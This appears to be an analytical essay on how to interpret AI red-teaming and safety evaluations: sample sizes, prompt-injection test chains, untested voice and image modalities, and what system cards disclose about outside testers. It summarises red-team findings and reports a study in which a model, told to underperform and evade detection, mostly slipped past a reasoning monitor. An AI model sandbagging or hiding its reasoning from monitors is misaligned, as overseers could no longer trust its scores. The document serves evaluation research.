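A good expert aims her attempts at the places where she expects a model to fail, which can greatly raise p, the chance that any one attempt exposes a failure. If a failure happens once in 10,000 ordinary requests but once in 100 of the requests an expert thinks of, she has a 63% chance of finding it in 100 attempts. By comparison, 65 undirected testers making 6,500 attempts between them have a 48% chance.

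GPT-4's red teamers found a failure of this kind. OpenAI reports that the model would sometimes write a song or poem praising a hate figure if the user supplied a picture of the person without naming them. Someone who studies extremist groups might test for this early on.

Information about the safeguards makes experts even more effective. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, four private red-teaming firms attacked the model through a special API that showed which layer of safeguards had blocked an attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which covered both how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocked and how well the model still performed. This is better evidence than the same number of attempts through an ordinary account, but it doesn't show whether some narrower trick would produce a single harmful answer.

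An expert's clean result applies mainly to the kind of input she tested. If she shows a model 100 borrowed hate symbols and it handles them all properly, she can put the failure rate for such symbols at no more than about 3%, but she has learned almost nothing about how often the model misreads prescriptions.

Treating similar prompts as independent can make the upper bound on an attack's success rate too low. To test whether a malicious email could hijack a dot, OpenAI had an automated attacker write an email, study the dot's response and try again. The attacker made 2,638 valid attempts, and none succeeded. If those attempts were independent, the upper bound would be 0.11%. But they came from only 100 chains, in which each new email revised the one before. If all the emails in a chain would succeed or fail together, OpenAI effectively had 100 trials, and the upper bound is 3%.

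The truth probably lies somewhere between. Statisticians estimate an effective number of trials with

effective n = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the average number of attempts per chain, here about 26, and ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a chain are, from 0 to 1. Even a modest ρ of 0.1 reduces 2,638 attempts to about 750 and raises the bound to 0.4%. OpenAI also ran a bulk test with 16,600 malicious emails. That looks far more impressive, but it delivered them in 100 runs, so in the worst case the bound is 3% again.

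OpenAI generated the emails in both tests with versions of GPT-Red, its automated red-teaming agent, and it also trains GPT-6 Astra against GPT-Red's attacks. More attempts won't reveal a weakness to a trick that GPT-Red never generates. This limit seems to matter, because attacks from outside OpenAI appear to have been harder to resist. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of hidden instructions, which would give an attacker about a 3% chance of success in 15 independent tries. On attacks from Gray Swan's public arena, the estimated chance within 15 tries was 8.5%. The scenarios differed, so the comparison is rough.

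For speech and images, a tester has to consider what varied between attempts. If a synthesiser reads out 1,000 requests in one voice, she has tested only one voice. OpenAI used 27 varied English voices and found no overall difference in GPT-4o's safety behaviour. Even if it had checked each voice thoroughly and found no problem with any, the formula would still allow for problems with about one voice in ten, however many prompts each voice had read. The 27 voices also came from volunteers in data-collection campaigns, who are not a random sample of English speakers.

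### Four gaps behind a reassuring result

A tester may report that a model seems safe when it isn't, and four different gaps can cause this. Each needs a different remedy.

| Gap | What the tester sees | What may be true | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested modality | The model refuses harmful typed requests | It complies when the request comes as a photograph or aloud | Run the same requests in the other modality |
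| Wrong checkpoint | An early version never copies a caller's voice | Later training has changed that | Repeat the main tests on the released version |
| Safeguards hiding ability | The model does badly on biology questions | It knows answers that it refused to give | Count refusals separately, or use a helpful-only model |
| Weak elicitation | The model fails a long task | It would succeed with better tools or more time | Raise the effort and see whether the score keeps rising |

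Refusals can lower a model's score enough to hide a warning sign. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3% on 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on biological knowledge, well below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning sign. Its score is 90.0% if every refusal is counted as correct, and about 86% if refusals are left out. Both are above 80%, so a tester who reported only the raw score would have wrongly placed the model below the warning level.

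The effect was even larger in hacking. With ordinary access, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that shows a security flaw is real. Under Daybreak Blue, a programme that reduces refusals for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. The lower figure mostly reflects OpenAI's policy on refusals, so a tester with a normal account would have learned very little about the model's ability.

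Weak elicitation is harder to detect because a model that lacks an ability and a model that was poorly tested can fail in the same way. OpenAI's experts asked GPT-6 Astra to break into a widely used web browser without human help. It succeeded after 29 hours against a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, then needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. An evaluator who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. For this reason, OpenAI describes its capability scores as a lower bound and says that more prompting, further training or longer runs could reveal greater capabilities.

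A model might also do badly on purpose. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately bad answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of inability than it was a year ago, even when testers can read the model's reasoning, though these results don't show that the model underperforms without instructions.

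An early checkpoint may look more dangerous than the public version because it lacks some safety training, or less dangerous because it lacks abilities that come later. Apollo tested what OpenAI calls a near-final, representative version of GPT-6 Astra, which is probably close enough for most purposes. But developers keep changing models after release. OpenAI's list of safety documents includes a separate card for GPT-Live-1.1 and an October update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two smaller models that were then about a month old. Incorrect test settings can also mislead. In September, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's published health scores because it had misconfigured the test.

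An untested modality is the worst of the four limits. Testers can adjust for refusals if they have counted them, and they can compare several versions of a model to estimate how fast it is changing. If nobody has played audio to the model, they have no results to adjust. Even a longer test with a better checkpoint and a helpful-only model would not measure how it handles speech if testers could only type to it.

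### When a text result can stand in

Testing everything in every modality would be wasteful, and a text result is sometimes enough. A dangerous text result is better evidence about other modalities than a reassuring one. If a model types out correct instructions for making a toxin, it has the knowledge, so a developer should assume that someone could get the same instructions aloud. If the model refuses the typed request, it might still give the instructions in response to a spoken one.

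A tester who knows how a product is designed can sometimes justify relying on text. If a voice assistant is a chain of separate models, text tests are enough for the language model, and she can spend the rest of her time checking whether the speech recogniser mishears people and the synthesiser mispronounces drug names. She can't rely on text tests in this way when a single network processes both text and audio, as in GPT-4o.

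OpenAI relied on similar arguments for GPT-Live. It didn't test whether the voice models could speed up AI research, because GPT-Live-1 had done worse than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several tests of intelligence. It also considered the hacking risk very limited, because the voice models can't run code and have few tools of their own. OpenAI says it will reassess its hacking safeguards before giving the models more tools.

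Both arguments are reasonable. A model that is weaker overall is unlikely to be the better AI researcher, and a model can't break into a server by talking unless something carries out its commands. The same reasoning would fail for risks that come from the voice, because a less intelligent model with a warm, familiar voice could well be better at getting a pensioner to read out her bank details.

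Where the design doesn't settle the question, testers need to measure the particular ability or rule. OpenAI gave GPT-4o 22 text-based tests of medical knowledge, and it beat GPT-4 Turbo on 21 of them. On one set of American medical licensing questions, it scored 89.4%, compared with GPT-4 Turbo's 78.2%. OpenAI had already found that refusals carried over from text to speech, but it wrote that further work would have to show whether medical performance did too. It was right not to assume so, because a diagnosis may depend on whether the patient said "fifteen" or "fifty", while a refusal may depend on a few alarming words.

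Intuition is a poor substitute for such measurements. Based on its persuasion study, OpenAI rated voice a lower risk than text, although GPT-4o's red teamers worried that false claims would be more persuasive when the model spoke them, especially with emotion. A week after the experiment, the effect of the AI conversations on people's opinions had shrunk to 0.8%, and the effect of the audio clips was slightly negative. The red teamers' worry was sensible and may still prove right for a better voice.

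How many paired requests does a tester need? Suppose she runs n requests in both text and speech. In b of them the answer is safe in text and unsafe in speech, and in c of them it is the other way round. Then

difference = (b − c) ÷ n

and when b and c are fairly close, the standard error is about √(b + c) ÷ n. The table shows a two-point drop in safety, the size OpenAI found for GPT-4o, at three sample sizes with invented counts.

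| Pairs | Worse in speech | Better in speech | Likely range of the true change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 4 | 4 points better to 8 worse |
| 1,000 | 60 | 40 | No change to 4 points worse |
| 10,000 | 600 | 400 | 1.4 to 2.6 points worse |

With 100 pairs, the tester can't rule out a serious decline. With 1,000, she can say that speech lowers the score by at most about four points. A drop of that size may be acceptable for requests for rude jokes but not for requests for advice on overdoses. Before she sees the results, she should decide how large a drop would matter.

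To let a text score stand in for a speech or image score, she would want at least the following:

- the same requests in both modalities, on the version the public will use and with the same safeguards;
- a separate comparison for each rule, because refusals can carry over when the protection of account numbers does not;
- enough pairs to exclude a drop that would matter;
- real recordings or photographs for part of the set, so that the result doesn't depend on one synthesiser or one style of picture.

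The permission should expire when the model changes. In Appen's tests, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded less often with an image than without one, but on GPT-5 the two rates were almost equal. More pairs will not help detect a fault that has no written counterpart. For example, GPT-4o sometimes spoke foreign languages in a non-native accent, which a transcript would not show.

### What system cards report about outside testers

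Readers usually check a model's system card to learn which of these gaps apply to it. OpenAI's cards from 2023 to 2026 vary widely in how much detail they give about outside testing. The table's information on Images 2.6 comes from Mediasat's report of the launch.

| Model and date | Inputs and outputs | Outside testers | Access | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, September 2023 | Text and images in, text out | Be My Eyes users, more than 1,000 alpha testers, and an uncounted group of experts | A product pilot, an alpha and early versions | Examples of faults in six areas |
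| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Text, images, audio and video in; text, images and audio out | More than 100 red teamers from 29 countries, METR, Apollo Research | Successive versions through an internal tool, then the iPhone app | Red teamers' findings in words; scores from METR and Apollo |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0, April 2026 | Text and images in, images out | One unnamed bioweapons expert | Finished pictures to judge | A few pictures might help a novice |
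| GPT-Live, July 2026 | Speech in and out | Red teamers, neither named nor counted | Three rounds without the outer safeguards | A list of problem areas, without rates |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Text and images in, text out | Gray Swan, UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and four unnamed firms | From protected versions to a helpful-only model | Detailed scores |
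| ChatGPT Images 2.5, September 2026 | Text and images in, images out | None mentioned | None described | OpenAI's own failure rates |
| ChatGPT Images 2.6, November 2026 | Text and images in, images and GIFs out | Picsart, fal and Higgsfield | Early use of the product | No safety findings in the launch report |

Published detail about outside testers has increased for OpenAI's main text models but decreased for speech and images. In 2024, readers could learn how many people had tested GPT-4o's voice, in how many languages and on what kind of version. Two years later, OpenAI says only that internal and external red teamers tested GPT-Live "across languages". This testing may have been just as thorough, but readers have less information to judge it by.

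Limited access leaves the most unknown about image generation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives exact counts for the company's own checks but mentions only one outside expert. For Images 2.5, OpenAI acknowledges that its automated labels may contain errors and that its results apply only to one fixed set of prompts. An outside tester with a new set of prompts could have checked whether the labels were accurate and whether the results held for other prompts.

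The vision section of GPT-6 Astra's card is a few lines long and covers only OpenAI's own tests, but SecureBio's results, much further down, include the Virology Capabilities Test, and most of that test's questions come with a picture. Gray Swan's attacks also included computer use, where a model may work from screenshots. Nearly everything else that outsiders did for the card concerned code, text or the model's reasoning, so the many outside evaluations provide good evidence about hacking and deception but rather thin evidence about how the model handles photographs.

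The same caution applies to the other large developers. METR, which has worked with both Anthropic and Meta, specialises in long autonomous tasks, so its name on a report is little evidence of how well a model reads X-rays. Google DeepMind and xAI have told the Future of Life Institute about their outside testers, but that information doesn't establish who tested which modality.

Researchers can fill some of these gaps without a company's invitation. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) compares seven models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. It covers text, image input and image generation under a single protocol, with standard benchmarks, deliberate attacks, tests in several languages and checks of compliance with rules. The results varied sharply from model to model, which is a good reason not to use one company's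 score in place of another's missing one. The study doesn't cover speech or video, and several of its models now have successors.

### What silence in a card means

When a card mentions no outside testers, outsiders may still have tested the model. OpenAI says the safeguards section of GPT-6 Astra's card summarises a longer internal report, which contains details that could help attackers. Testing can also continue after a card comes out. When OpenAI published the GPT-4o card in August 2024, outsiders were still red teaming the API. Contracts may keep other results private.

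Silence is still some evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the developer would be to mention a test. Let q be the probability a reader gave to outside testing before opening the card, and m the chance that the developer would have mentioned it. After finding nothing, the reader should put the probability at

q(1 − m) ÷ [q(1 − m) + (1 − q)]

If a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that outsiders tested a model, finding no mention of a test lowers that probability to 9% if the developer mentions nine in ten outside tests, but only to 41% if it mentions three in ten. OpenAI named five evaluators in GPT-6 Astra's card, so if it named none in a future flagship card, readers would have reason to think that something had changed. Its image cards are short and have included little about outside testers, so the lack of any mention for Images 2.5 is much weaker evidence that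 no outside testing took place.

Developers could save readers from guessing by stating in each model card who outside the company tested each modality, and which version and safeguards they had. If nobody outside the company tested a modality, developers could state that too.
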